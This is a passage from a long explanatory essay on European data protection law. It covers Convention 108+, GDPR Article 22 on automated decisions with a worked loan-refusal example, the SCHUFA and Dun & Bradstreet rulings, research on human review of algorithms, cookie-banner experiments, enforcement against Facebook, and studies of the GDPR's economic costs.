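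Accountability depends on organisations knowing the law and expecting somebody to check. In 2010, after 21 years of a statutory right of access, the Irish data protection commissioner's office wrote that the right still came as "a complete surprise" to some controllers. The office had no explicit power to carry out inspections until 2003, when it made six, and it made almost 100 in 2017. Even if all the 2017 inspections had been of registered organisations, they would have covered only about one in 70. Complaints rose much faster, from 25 investigated in 1990 to 2,642 in 2017, so the public did much of the supervising.

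### How long the laws took

Each instrument took years to get from a proposal to a rule that people could rely on, and the technology did not wait.

| Instrument | First proposal | Adoption | Application | Time taken | What spread meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convention 108 | Drafting began in 1976 | Opened for signature in January 1981 | October 1985, in the first five states | About 9 years | Personal computers, Minitel terminals |
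| Directive | July 1990 | October 1995 | October 1998, the deadline for member states | Just over 8 years | The web, search engines, digital mobile phones |
| GDPR | January 2012 | April 2016 | May 2018 | 6 years and 4 months | Smart speakers, neural networks that recognise images |
| Convention 108+ | November 2012 | May 2018 | Not in force in early December 2026 | Over 14 years so far | Both of the above, and chatbots built on large language models |

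An older law usually applied in the meantime, so these figures are a poor measure of how long people went without protection. Facebook, for example, never operated in Europe without a data protection law. The figures also understate how long legislators took to act, because they start with a formal proposal. The European Parliament had asked for common rules 15 years before the Commission proposed any. According to Silicon Republic, social networking first appeared in the Irish commissioner's annual reports in 2006, six years before the Commission proposed the GDPR and 12 before it applied.

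The directive's timing also complicates the claim that data protection law was a response to automated processing. The Commission proposed the directive because national laws differed and the single market was approaching. Computers had prompted those national laws, but they were not the immediate reason for the directive. The web cannot have prompted it either, because the proposal came before the web was open to the public. Technology is a more plausible cause of the GDPR, although the Commission wanted that law to boost the digital economy as well as strengthen people's rights online.

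Convention 108+ has taken the longest of the four, mostly for reasons unrelated to its content. The treaty's expert committee adopted its proposals in November 2012, and a second committee finished revising them in December 2014. The drafters then waited for the EU to complete the GDPR, met again to settle the remaining issues, and sent the text to the governments in June 2016. The governments adopted it two years later and urged one another to bring it into force within three years of its opening for signature, which would have meant by October 2021.

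Convention 108+ needs 38 ratifications to come into force. Nine states ratified it between April and November 2023, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Protocol amending the Convention for the Protection of Individuals*. None did in 2024, and Greece and Monaco followed in March 2025. Moldova became the 34th on 15 May 2026, according to the Council of Europe's *Republic of Moldova Becomes the 34th State to Ratify the Convention 108+* (2026). There is no sign of a 35th, and the Council of Europe's monthly list, *Recent Changes for Treaties* (2026), shows none for September, October or November. In September the treaty committee's bureau was still encouraging states to finish their procedures, according to the Council of Europe's *The Data Protection Unit Contributed to Several Events* (2026). If ratifications continue at the rate since late 2023, three in two and a half years, the treaty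 would come into force around the end of 2029.

Until then, the 1981 text remains binding. This makes little difference for EU members, because the GDPR already requires more. It matters more for the other parties, whose treaty obligations date from the mainframe era. At its June 2026 meeting, described in the Council of Europe's *50th plenary meeting of the Committee of Convention 108 (T-PD)* (2026), the committee continued drafting guidelines on neuroscience and on systems based on large language models. Guidelines don't need ratification, so they may well be ready before the updated treaty takes effect.

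### "Automatic" leaves the title

The 1981 treaty had the word "Automatic" in its title. The modernised treaty omits it from both the title and Article 1, and states can no longer exclude structured paper files.

The 2018 change of title does not undermine the weaker historical claim, that computers prompted the laws, because it cannot change why people wanted a treaty in the 1970s. The drafters of the new text also cited the growing use of new information and communication technologies as a reason for revising the treaty, along with the globalisation of processing and increasing flows of data.

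There is less support for the strong form of the claim, that the properties of computers determined what the laws require. If they had, the rules should have changed considerably once the treaty no longer depended on automation, but the new text kept purpose limitation, accuracy, security, access and correction with modest changes. These rules can be applied to a card index as they stand, as the HEW committee suspected in 1973.

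Some of the newer duties, however, have no equivalent in paper filing. These include privacy-friendly default settings, the GDPR's right to take one's data to a competing service in a form its computers can read, and the right to contest a decision made by computer alone. The strong form would look considerably more plausible if tested on the additions since 1995 instead of on the original principles. It still would not explain everything, since impact assessments and compliance records are general tools of regulation, and environmental law had used impact assessments for decades.

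Another, simpler explanation for the missing word is that "automatic" had come to exclude hardly anything. In 1981 it distinguished payroll records on a mainframe from paper files in a cabinet, but by 2018 very little processing took place without a computer.

The distinction between automated and manual processing survives in the definitions of Convention 108+ and the GDPR, which both exclude unstructured paper records. The law would have covered the note about the home visit if the caseworker's colleague had typed it into a phone, but not if the colleague had written it on a loose sheet and left it in a desk drawer.

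## 1978 to 2026: The rule on decisions made by machine

Most rules in data protection law govern what data an organisation may collect, how long it may keep them and who may see them. An organisation could obey all of these and still leave a computer to decide who gets a loan. One rule, which first appeared in France in 1978, deals with the decision itself. It is the part of data protection law that comes closest to regulating AI.

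### From a computed profile to Article 22

The French law of January 1978, which followed the SAFARI scandal, forbade courts to base any judgment of a person's behaviour on a computer-generated profile. Public offices and companies could use such a profile, but not as the only basis for a decision. The law also gave people the right to know and dispute the data and reasoning behind automated results used against them. The right to dispute the reasoning would have helped the welfare claimant, because the HEW committee's principles covered only the records.

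Convention 108 contained no such rule, and the OECD's experts had decided against a general right to reasons. The rule remained unusual until Article 15 of the 1995 directive made it compulsory across the EU. In 1990 the European Commission justified it by saying that people have an interest in taking part in decisions that matter to them, and lose the chance to do so if an institution judges them only by their "data shadow". Two years later the Commission added that it feared the output of sophisticated software would look so objective that human decision-makers would give it too much weight and abandon their own responsibility. The drafters of Convention 108+ later argued that human dignity requires safeguards so that organisations do not treat people as mere objects.

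These reasons call for different remedies. If the concern is participation or dignity, the person needs a hearing. The worry about undue trust in computers is harder to reconcile with the rule, which stops applying once a human plays a real part in the decision, even though that human may trust the computer too much.

| Text | Decisions covered | When a computer may decide alone | What the person can demand |
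|---|---|---|---|
| French law, 1978 | Decisions that assess behaviour, based on a computed profile | Never; courts may not rely on the profile at all | To know and dispute the data and the reasoning |
| Directive, Article 15 | Decisions with legal or significant effects, based solely on processing that evaluates a person's work, creditworthiness, conduct and so on | For a contract, if the person gets what they asked for or has safeguards; if a law allows it and adds safeguards | Safeguards such as a chance to put their view; the logic involved |
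| GDPR, Article 22 | Decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, based solely on automated processing of any kind | If necessary for a contract; if a law allows it and adds safeguards; with explicit consent | Human intervention, a chance to put their view and contest the decision; meaningful information about the logic |
| Convention 108+, Article 9 | Decisions that significantly affect a person, based solely on automated processing | If the controller takes the person's views into account; if a law allows it and adds safeguards | To have their views considered; to learn the reasoning |

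The French rule on profiles and the directive covered only programs that evaluated people. They might not have covered the welfare office's program, which only added one income to another. Article 22 of the GDPR is broader and would cover it, because it does not require an evaluation. But the GDPR also made the rule easier to avoid by adding consent as an exception.

The rule on decisions made by machine is some of the best evidence for the strong form of the historical claim, since it makes no sense for a paper file. But most countries with a data protection law in 1980 did not have the rule, although all of them had computers.

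### A refused loan, element by element

Suppose a man applies to his bank for €8,000 to repair a roof. A credit agency scores him 41 out of 100, based on his payment history and recent changes of address, and the bank's policy is to refuse anyone below 50. A clerk opens the application, sees the score and a red warning, and confirms the refusal half a minute later.

Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a bank will argue that it does not apply when a clerk was involved. The EU's data protection authorities warned in guidelines completed in February 2018 that a controller cannot avoid the article by pretending that a person was involved. Under the guidelines, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the result, and must consider all the relevant data.

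The Future of Privacy Forum's *GDPR and the AI Act interplay* describes cases involving Portuguese students whose university monitored their exams with software, Dutch applicants for gun permits, and Austrian jobseekers. In these cases, a human reviewer's power to decide did not settle whether a machine alone had made the decision. Reviewers also needed clear instructions or training on when to follow or depart from the computer's recommendation. In 2021 an Amsterdam court accepted that Uber's staff had taken a real part in shutting drivers out of the app for alleged fraud, but in April 2023 the appeal court found the human role little more than symbolic.

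By these standards, the article probably still covers the refusal, even though the clerk spent half a minute on it. The article would not apply if the clerk read the man's payslips, asked about the changes of address and regularly approved people with low scores.

The decision must also have legal effects or affect the person in a similarly significant way. Nobody has a legal right to a loan, so the refusal does not change the man's legal position. However, the GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a decision the article covers. It is less clear whether the article covers smaller refusals. In cases against Uber and its competitor Ola, the Amsterdam district court considered how sensitive the data were, whether the effects were temporary, whether they influenced the drivers' conduct and how much money was at stake. A leaking roof would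 weigh heavily in such a test, while a shop's refusal to sell somebody headphones in instalments might not.

Even a solely automated refusal is lawful if one of the three exceptions applies. The bank's best argument is that automation is necessary for the contract, because it could not assess thousands of applicants by hand. But the authorities interpret "necessary" strictly in their guidelines, and the argument is weaker for a bank that already pays clerks to open every file. Consent is doubtful too, because the GDPR requires it to be freely given, and the man may have no other way to get the loan.

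If the contract exception or consent covers the refusal, the bank must still let him obtain human intervention, express his view and contest the decision. It may not base the decision on sensitive data, such as health data, unless he gives explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest allows it. Some authorities have asked for more than the article lists. Italy's data protection authority fined the delivery companies Deliveroo and Foodinho for failing to check that their automated decisions about riders, and the data behind them, were accurate. Slovakia's Constitutional Court held that when state agencies assess people automatically, the law should provide further protection, which could include checks on the system's error rate.

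Article 22 applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a bank that wants to avoid it has good reason to employ a reviewer. If the clerk's review is meaningful, the man loses the rights the article provides, even though the clerk may be wrong. He keeps them if the review is a formality, but he cannot see the clerk's screen or instructions to check whether it is.

### When a credit score is itself a decision

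The EU's Court of Justice dealt with part of this problem in the *SCHUFA* case. A lender had turned down a woman in Germany after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, the country's main credit agency. She asked the agency for information about her data and asked it to delete entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers made the decisions. Hesse's data protection commissioner, whose office dates back to the Act of 1970, rejected her complaint, and she took the case to an administrative court in Wiesbaden.

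The Wiesbaden court asked whether calculating a score could itself be an automated decision, because it was concerned about a gap in protection. If only the lender makes a decision, the rules on automated decisions do not require the agency to explain the logic behind the score to the person. They do require the lender to explain it, but the lender usually cannot, because it does not know how the agency arrived at the score.

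In December 2023 the Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is a decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person. According to the Wiesbaden court, a low score led lenders to refuse a loan in almost every case. The Court of Justice also held that Article 22 prohibits such decisions in principle, whether or not the person invokes it.

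After this ruling, having a clerk at the bank review applications does much less to protect the credit agency. If the clerk confirms nearly every refusal, the agency has already made the decision, and nobody at the agency reviewed it. But the court did not say how heavily a lender must rely on a score for the score to count as a decision. A bank that refuses 99 in 100 low-scoring applicants surely draws strongly on the score, but one that refuses 70 might not, and the agency may not know how many the bank refuses.

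In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the Court of Justice considered what a sufficient explanation must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth about €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Austria's data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of the assessment, and a federal court found that it had not done so. The city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing that judgment, declined to act because it thought Dun & Bradstreet had already said enough. Another Austrian court then referred the question to the Court of Justice.

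A February 2025 ruling requires an agency to explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data to reach the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this requirement. Telling the person how far different data would have changed the outcome may be enough. If the agency claims a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which weighs the two sides' interests. National law cannot make trade secrecy an automatic ground for refusing a request.

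According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the Austrian and Icelandic data protection authorities had already ordered companies to disclose which variables went into a credit or marketing score, how they affected it and why the person received that score.

The man with the leaking roof might learn that two changes of address in one year had lowered his score by 12 points, and that he would have passed without them. If one of the moves never happened, he could have the record corrected and apply again. But he would not learn from the explanation whether it is reasonable to score people by how often they move, or whether the scoring is discriminatory. *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2020) gives the similar example of a bank that refuses loans on its website, where customers cannot see whether it turns down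 a disproportionate share of women. Somebody would have to compare the results of many applicants to find that out, but the right to an explanation belongs to each applicant separately.

### Whether reviewers correct the computer

Article 22 relies on the idea that a human who can intervene will improve the decision. But Zuiderveen Borgesius argues that people may follow a computer's recommendation because it seems rational or infallible, or because following it reduces their own responsibility. Many of the risks are therefore similar whether or not a human formally makes the decision.

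The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran the experiment closest to the loan example and published it in 2025 as *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*. Its researchers recruited 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Some received recommendations from a fair AI system and others from one that discriminated, and both groups were equally likely to follow them. Participants with the fair system made less gender-biased choices, although their own biases still had an effect. In later interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness. People may be more careful at work, where a real applicant could complain, but they also have a queue of cases to get through.

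From 2014, Polish job centres used a computer to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the result but did so in only 0.58% of cases, according to official figures that Niklas and colleagues cite in *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (2015). It seems unlikely that the computer was right nearly every time, since it worked from a short questionnaire.

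More frequent human intervention would not necessarily improve decisions. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied American judges who could override an algorithm's recommendations on bail. When they did, 90% performed worse than the algorithm, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The remaining 10% did better than the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness.

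There is also evidence that people can catch a computer's mistakes. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a technical fault made the system show some wrong risk scores. The staff did not know about the fault, but they were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They had other information, including what the caller had told them.

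Poor human review does not prove that the computer should decide alone. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2025), Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues reported a randomised trial from Dane County, Wisconsin. Showing a judge computed risk scores did not significantly improve the accuracy of decisions on cash bail. But decisions based on the scores alone were generally worse than the judge's, whether or not the judge had seen the scores.

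The results differ partly because the hotline staff had independent information about the case, whereas the bank's clerk has only a number and a red warning. Requiring a human to take part achieves little unless the law also addresses what that person sees, how much time they have and what happens to them if they disagree with the computer's output.

### The British and European plans to loosen the rule

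Britain kept the GDPR's text as national law after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has since replaced Article 22. Under the new rules, which took effect in February 2026, an organisation no longer needs one of the three exceptions for most solely automated decisions. It can usually rely on an ordinary lawful ground, including legitimate interests. Strict conditions remain for significant decisions that use sensitive data.

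The organisation must tell the person about the decision and let them comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it. The Act also defines a solely automated decision as one without "meaningful human involvement" and lets ministers make regulations about what counts as meaningful. A British bank could therefore refuse a loan automatically on the basis of its legitimate interests, and involve a human only if the applicant objected.

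The European Commission's Digital Omnibus would not go as far. The Commission proposed replacing the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision with a statement that such decisions are allowed "only where" one of the three existing exceptions applies. It also proposed specifying that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it.

EDRi (2026), a network of European digital rights organisations, objects that this abandons the model of a prohibition with limited exceptions. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, also sees a move away from the general ban. Read literally, though, "only where" still forbids everything outside the exceptions, much as the Court of Justice interpreted the article in *SCHUFA*. The greater risk is that courts, which tend to interpret exceptions to a right narrowly, may be more generous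 if the text starts with a permission.

The change to "necessary" has clearer consequences. The bank could no longer lose its argument just because its clerks could have assessed the application. EDRi (2026) argues that the change would weaken one of the GDPR's strongest safeguards. The change would also matter beyond banking, since the exception covers any contract, including an employment contract.

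The member states have accepted only part of this. An early compromise text dropped the change to the article's structure, and EDRi welcomed that in its *Assessment of the first draft* (March 2026). The Council of the EU's draft negotiating position from June, *Proposal for a REGULATION OF THE EUROPEAN PARLIAMENT AND OF THE COUNCIL* (2026), again describes a right not to be subject to these decisions but keeps the Commission's clarification about contracts. Its preamble adds that a controller with several equally effective automated methods should use a less intrusive one.

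The member states' ambassadors agreed on a final position on 21 October. *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026) reports late changes on trade secrets and on the burdens on small companies, but none on automated decisions, so the June clause probably survived. The clause cannot become law until the member states and the European Parliament agree on a text. Parliament expects to have its own position in February (Rudl, 2026, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*).

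### The arguments for and against loosening

The stated reason for the Council's draft is legal certainty. A bank that wants to automate its lending has to guess whether a court will consider automation necessary. The cheapest way to reduce the risk is to pay someone to approve each decision with a click. If the studies of human review are right, this often protects nobody. A rule that openly allowed automation but required an explanation and an appeal might protect applicants better than this kind of approval.

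Supporters can also point out that human decisions are not a neutral standard. Zuiderveen Borgesius describes a British medical school that used a computer program in the 1980s to select applicants. The program discriminated against women and people with an immigrant background because the school had trained it on its staff's earlier decisions, which were biased against the same groups. Returning the work to the staff would not have made admissions fair. But a biased program can affect every applicant, whereas a biased admissions officer affects only the files he or she reads.

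The main argument against loosening the rule is that it leaves more of the work to the person affected. Someone who receives an automated refusal has to understand it, suspect a mistake and object. An applicant who assumes the bank was right will not ask for a human to review the decision. The present rule requires the organisation to justify automation before anyone complains.

The proposed contract clause also leaves unclear what "necessary" would still require. If it does not matter that a human could have made the decision, an organisation might describe almost any automated decision about a customer or job applicant as necessary. The requirement to prefer a less intrusive automated method would help only if another automated method existed.

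The evidence on human review weakens the case for the ban more than the case for the safeguards. An explanation and a chance to correct the data can help the man with the leaking roof even if the average clerk would have refused him too. British law keeps those safeguards but drops most of the ban. The safeguards still apply only when no human took a meaningful part in the decision, so a British bank can avoid them by showing that a clerk did.

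If the rule is used as a model for AI law, "solely" may be the word most worth leaving out. The EU has already left it out for consumer credit. Under a 2023 directive, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026, a borrower can ask for an explanation, express a view and request a review whenever a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data. The borrower has these rights even if a clerk has read the file carefully.

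## 2018 to 2026: How the GDPR has worked in practice

A borrower who wants someone to review a credit decision has to ask. Much of data protection law similarly relies on people to read notices, give or refuse consent, and complain when something goes wrong. The GDPR has applied since May 2018, long enough for researchers to measure how people make these choices, how authorities handle complaints and what the rules cost businesses.

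### Why consent fails at scale

Consent is one of the GDPR's six lawful grounds for processing personal data, and the one people encounter most often, usually in a cookie banner. The banners predate the GDPR, because the EU's ePrivacy Directive has required websites since a 2009 amendment to get consent before storing cookies that are not strictly necessary. Many sites treated continued browsing as consent, which the GDPR made untenable by requiring a clear, active and freely given choice.

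The American law professor Daniel Solove set out the main objection to this approach in 2013, in *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma*. He used "privacy self-management" to describe laws that give people information and choices, then leave them to weigh the benefits and drawbacks. One problem is that hardly anyone reads privacy notices, and those who do often misunderstand them or judge the risks badly. Clearer notices might help with that, but Solove also described problems that even a patient, well-informed reader could not overcome.

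One difficulty is the number of organisations whose notices a person would have to read. Americans in a later experiment visited an average of 53 websites a week. At ten minutes per notice, reading one for each site would take nearly nine hours.

Another problem with consent is that harmless pieces of data can reveal sensitive facts when combined. Suppose a woman lets a supermarket record her purchases and a map service record her journeys. A company that buys both sets of data may work out that she is pregnant. She could not have weighed this risk when she agreed to either, because it depended on data she had not yet supplied and a company she had never heard of. The judges in the German census case dealt with the same problem by limiting what officials could do with the data, rather than asking citizens to approve each use. Solove added that the benefit of agreeing usually comes at once,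 while any harm comes later and is hard to trace to a particular decision.

Solove did not want to abolish consent, because the state would then decide which uses of data are acceptable and could prohibit some that people would gladly choose. *Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2014) similarly distinguishes between empowering people and protecting them. Many people click "I agree" to anything, but a company must still secure their data and may not freely use it for new purposes. Much of the GDPR therefore still protects people when consent fails. The failure of consent also supports Yang and Yan's proposal to rely less on individual control and more on holding institutions accountable.

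### Experiments with cookie banners

The largest early experiment on cookie banners took place on a German shopping website. For *(Un)informed Consent* (2019), Utz, Degeling and colleagues showed different banners to 82,890 visitors over four months. Some banners listed the purposes of the cookies, or the companies behind them, with a box for each. About 30% of mobile users and 10% of desktop users accepted everything when the boxes were already ticked, compared with fewer than 0.1% of users when the boxes were empty.

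Most of these visitors stayed on the site for less than ten seconds, so they may have been unusually careless. But Cookiebot, which supplies banners, gave the researchers records from about 2,000 other sites, where the pattern was even stronger. Among people who made a choice, 99% accepted when the boxes were already ticked and 6% accepted when they were empty. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in October 2019 that a pre-ticked box is not valid consent.

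Websites could still make refusal harder to find. *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues, 2020) found that consent rose by 22 to 23 percentage points when the first page of a banner had no button for refusing. Showing more detailed choices on that page lowered consent by 8 to 20 points. The experiment had only 40 participants, so the exact figures are uncertain.

*Designing Consent* (Farronato, Fradkin and Lin, 2025), a larger study, confirms that hiding an option affects what people choose. In the study, 563 Americans installed a browser extension that showed them one of six banner designs at random as they browsed and passed their choices on to the websites where it could. When every option was visible, people accepted all cookies on 61% of ordinary visits, refused them on 14% and closed the banner without choosing on 22%. Hiding the refuse option behind an extra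 click cut refusals by 9 percentage points, while hiding the accept button cut acceptances by 43 points. Changing the colour or order of the buttons had much less effect.

People in both the German and American studies mostly did whatever took the least effort. Almost none of the German visitors accepted everything, which required ticking several boxes, while most of the Americans, who could accept everything with one click, did so. Neither figure therefore measures how many people want tracking. The Americans had also agreed to let researchers watch their browsing for $7.50, which people who care a great deal about privacy would probably not do.

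Just over half of the American participants also thought that closing the banner meant refusing cookies, although most American sites treat this as acceptance.

### Whether websites follow the rules

Cookie banners have improved from a very low starting point. Nouwens and colleagues found that only 11.8% of the designs they examined met the minimum requirements they had drawn from European law. Dimova, Toubiana and colleagues (2026), in *A history of GDPR cookie banner compliance*, used archived web pages to follow 11,364 sites in 30 countries. Among the 2,479 sites that had a banner throughout, the share that let visitors both accept and refuse rose from 2.94% in September 2018 to 30.66% six years later. The trend is more reliable than the exact percentages, because the archives lacked parts of many pages and, in a check on 500 sites, the software found only about half of the banners that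 a manual search did.

A person who refuses cookies cannot assume that tracking has stopped. *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Cookie Notice Privacy and Accessibility* (2026) tested 602 sites by refusing cookies and found that 62% sent more requests to trackers afterwards than before the refusal. The average increase was small, so refusing did limit tracking, but it did not remove the trackers that were already running when the page opened. Some of these requests may not need consent, so the 62% figure does not measure how many sites broke the law.

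### The Council keeps the banners

Answering even a fair banner takes time. Participants in the American experiment spent an average of 7.3 seconds on the version with every option in view. Farronato and colleagues estimate that if every site had such a banner, the lost time would be worth about $4 per person per week, at a wage of $36 an hour. They also estimate that a single choice in the browser would leave users $3.70 a week better off than the best possible banner, and that even people whose choices varied from site to site would gain.

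The European Commission's Digital Omnibus proposed that browsers send websites a machine-readable signal of the user's choice about consent, which websites would have to respect. A site that still asked for consent would have to let people refuse with one click, and it could not ask again for six months after a refusal.

Media companies objected, although the Commission had exempted them from the signal. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU, 2026) argued that central consent settings would make it harder for media services to reach their audiences. ACT, which represents commercial broadcasters, said that the limits on asking for consent would make it harder to process the data that fund programmes. By contrast, Robin Berjon, a technologist who works on digital policy, calls banners "privacy theatre" in *A Real Digital Omnibus for European Competitiveness and Security* and expects signals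 to be better for users and for businesses that depend on advertising, including the media.

PPC Land, a trade publication on advertising, reports that the Council, which represents the member states, removed the browser-level signal in June 2026 after lobbying in which Google played a central part. According to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, Germany and France had warned that the signal could harm the European economy. In its October position, which it still has to negotiate with Parliament, the Council rejects the browser-level choice and keeps the cookie rules in the ePrivacy Directive.

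The Council instead proposes a longer list of cookies that need no consent. Rijo counts six exempt purposes, including measuring advertisements that match the page rather than the reader. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) mentions others, including measuring audiences and keeping a device secure. A website would also have to wait four months before asking for consent again. Rijo describes this as a wait after a refusal, while *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* says it would apply after either answer. Germany thought three months was enough and voted against the whole position, as did Austria and Estonia.

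Under these rules, a local newspaper could drop its banner if it only counts its readers, but not if it sells targeted advertising. Somebody who regularly reads 50 sites that sell targeted advertising might still have to refuse 150 times a year. The Council would therefore reduce the number of banners without addressing Solove's objection, because people would still have to decide site by site.

### A complaint about Facebook, step by step

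When someone complains about a company that operates across the EU, the data protection authority in the country of its main European establishment leads the case. Many large American technology companies have their European headquarters in Dublin, so Ireland's Data Protection Commission leads many of the most important cases.

On 25 May 2018, the day the GDPR began to apply, the privacy group noyb filed a complaint against Facebook on behalf of an Austrian user. The group was founded by the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems and brings privacy cases across Europe. Facebook had told its users to accept new terms or give up their accounts, and noyb called this forced consent. Facebook replied that it did not need consent for personalised advertising, because the advertising was part of the service it provided under its contract with users.

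| Step | What the GDPR provides | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint | A person can complain to the authority where they live | Austria's authority received the complaint on 25 May 2018 |
| Investigation | The lead authority takes over the case | Ireland opened its inquiry in August 2018 |
| Draft decision | The lead authority sends a draft to the other authorities concerned, which have four weeks to object | Ireland sent its draft in October 2021, and ten of 47 authorities objected |
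| Dispute | If the authorities cannot agree, a board of all the national authorities decides by vote | The board decided on 5 December 2022 |
| Final decision | The lead authority applies the board's ruling within a month | Ireland fined the company €210 million on 31 December 2022 |

The 47 authorities outnumber the member states because Germany has one for each of its states. The disagreement was about the central question in the complaint, whether Facebook's contract could justify the advertising. In its draft, Ireland accepted that Facebook could in principle rely on the contract, and proposed fining it €28 million to €36 million for explaining this badly. The board ruled that the contract did not justify the advertising and made Ireland raise the fine.

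The case took four years and seven months, and users waited even longer for any practical result. Facebook's parent company, by then renamed Meta, switched its legal basis to legitimate interests in April 2023. It began asking European users that November to either consent or pay for a subscription.

On the same day in May 2018, noyb also complained about Google to France's authority, the CNIL, which fined the company €50 million in January 2019, less than eight months later. Google's Irish office did not yet make the relevant decisions about data, so there was no lead authority and the CNIL could act alone, as Italy's authority did against ChatGPT in 2023. The CNIL did not have to transfer the case, send a draft decision to other countries' authorities or wait for a vote. The two cases also differed in other ways, and the CNIL was larger and more experienced than the Irish authority.

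Without the lead-authority system, a company could face contradictory orders from dozens of authorities about one service. But the system also makes one small country's authority responsible for people all over Europe, and a government that wants to attract foreign companies has little reason to welcome strict enforcement. It is difficult to prove from the length of a case that this incentive has slowed enforcement, since an authority that expects a rich company to appeal also has reason to work slowly.

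In November 2025 the EU adopted a regulation on GDPR procedure, which will apply from April 2027. It sets common rules on which complaints authorities must accept and when companies and complainants can comment. Authorities will normally have 15 months to investigate a cross-border case, with up to 12 more for the most complex, and 12 months for straightforward cases under a simplified procedure. Ireland took more than three years to produce its Facebook draft, which is longer than any of these deadlines allows.

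### Fines, complaints and staff

The law firm DLA Piper counted about €7.1 billion in GDPR fines between May 2018 and late January 2026, including roughly €1.2 billion in the final year. Ireland imposed more than half of the total. A few cases account for much of the sum, including a €1.2 billion fine on Meta in 2023 for sending Europeans' data to the United States. Companies have appealed many of the biggest fines, so the authorities have collected much less than they have imposed.

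Data protection authorities rarely impose fines. They receive more than 100,000 complaints a year, according to the European Commission's 2024 report on the GDPR. From the authorities' own statistics for 2018 to 2023, noyb calculated that 1.3% of their cases ended in a fine. noyb files many complaints itself, so it has an interest in this figure. The figure also needs careful interpretation, because countries count cases differently and many complaints are trivial or end when the company hands over the data. An authority that fines few companies might be doing well if it persuades the rest to obey. But a company that expects only a 1% chance of a fine, several years from now, may decide to take the risk.

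For a 2024 study, the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights interviewed 70 people who worked for data protection authorities across all 27 member states, and many of them described a shortage of staff and money. Authorities have to deal with complaints, which leaves little time for investigations they choose themselves. Those investigations may uncover more serious problems than a complaint about, for example, an unanswered letter, because hardly anyone can see that a website is passing data to a broker.

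The shortage is worse in some countries than in others. The budget of Ireland's data protection authority rose from €11.7 million in 2018 to €26.2 million in 2023. The authority issued nearly all of its largest fines after 2020, when it had more money but also more experience and some finished investigations.

### What the rules cost businesses

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019. It found that the GDPR led about a third of the available apps to leave, and that the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. Using a model of supply and demand, it estimated that consumers would lose about a third of the benefit they get from apps in the long run.

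Most apps have very few users, so the loss of a third of apps was probably less serious than it sounds. The fall in new apps matters more, because nobody can tell in advance which new apps will become popular. Almost any app in the store could have European users, so the study has no clearly unaffected group for comparison, and other changes in 2018 may explain part of the result.

*Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) had a better comparison group. It used seven years of records from a large cloud-computing provider to compare firms in the EU with similar ones in the United States. After the GDPR, the European firms stored 26% less data and did 15% less computing than the American ones. The law's estimated effect was equivalent to a 20% rise in the cost of data. Some American firms also serve Europeans and have to follow the GDPR, so the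 true effect may be larger.

How to interpret these figures depends on which data firms deleted, and a cloud provider's bills don't show that. A firm that deletes ten years of old customer records may be practising data minimisation, as legislators wanted, but deleting records it needs to detect fraud would be a loss.

The GDPR may also have helped large companies at first. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) recorded which outside technology suppliers more than 27,000 websites used. A week after the GDPR took effect, the sites used 15% fewer suppliers for EU visitors. They tended to drop the smaller ones, so the market became 17% more concentrated, mostly to the advantage of Google and Facebook. Both effects had faded by the end of 2018, except among advertising suppliers, which regulators were watching most closely.

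*The Effect of Privacy Regulation on the Data Industry* (Aridor, Che and Salz, 2023) provides some evidence of what people gained. It uses data from a company that tracked visitors to travel websites. After the GDPR took effect, the company could observe 12.5% fewer people, which suggests that many wanted to refuse tracking and now could. The people who remained were easier to track and worth more to advertisers, which made up for part of the lost revenue.

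None of these studies can measure the harm that the law prevented. When a firm deletes old records, thieves can no longer steal them, but no data set records the thefts this prevents. The app study measures benefit by how much people use an app, regardless of what the app does with their data. The banner study counts the seconds people lose and infers the rest from their choices, although many did not know what closing a banner would do. A fair estimate of the law's net cost would need figures for fraud, discrimination and intrusion in a Europe without the GDPR, and these do not exist.

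Newer work examines the cost of particular rules rather than of the law as a whole. *Designing Consent* (Farronato, Fradkin and Lin 2026), the May 2026 version of the American experiment, finds that browser controls improve users' welfare by 150% more than a ban on manipulative designs does. Browser controls had a considerably larger advantage in the 2025 version, so the size of the advantage evidently depends on how the researchers model it.

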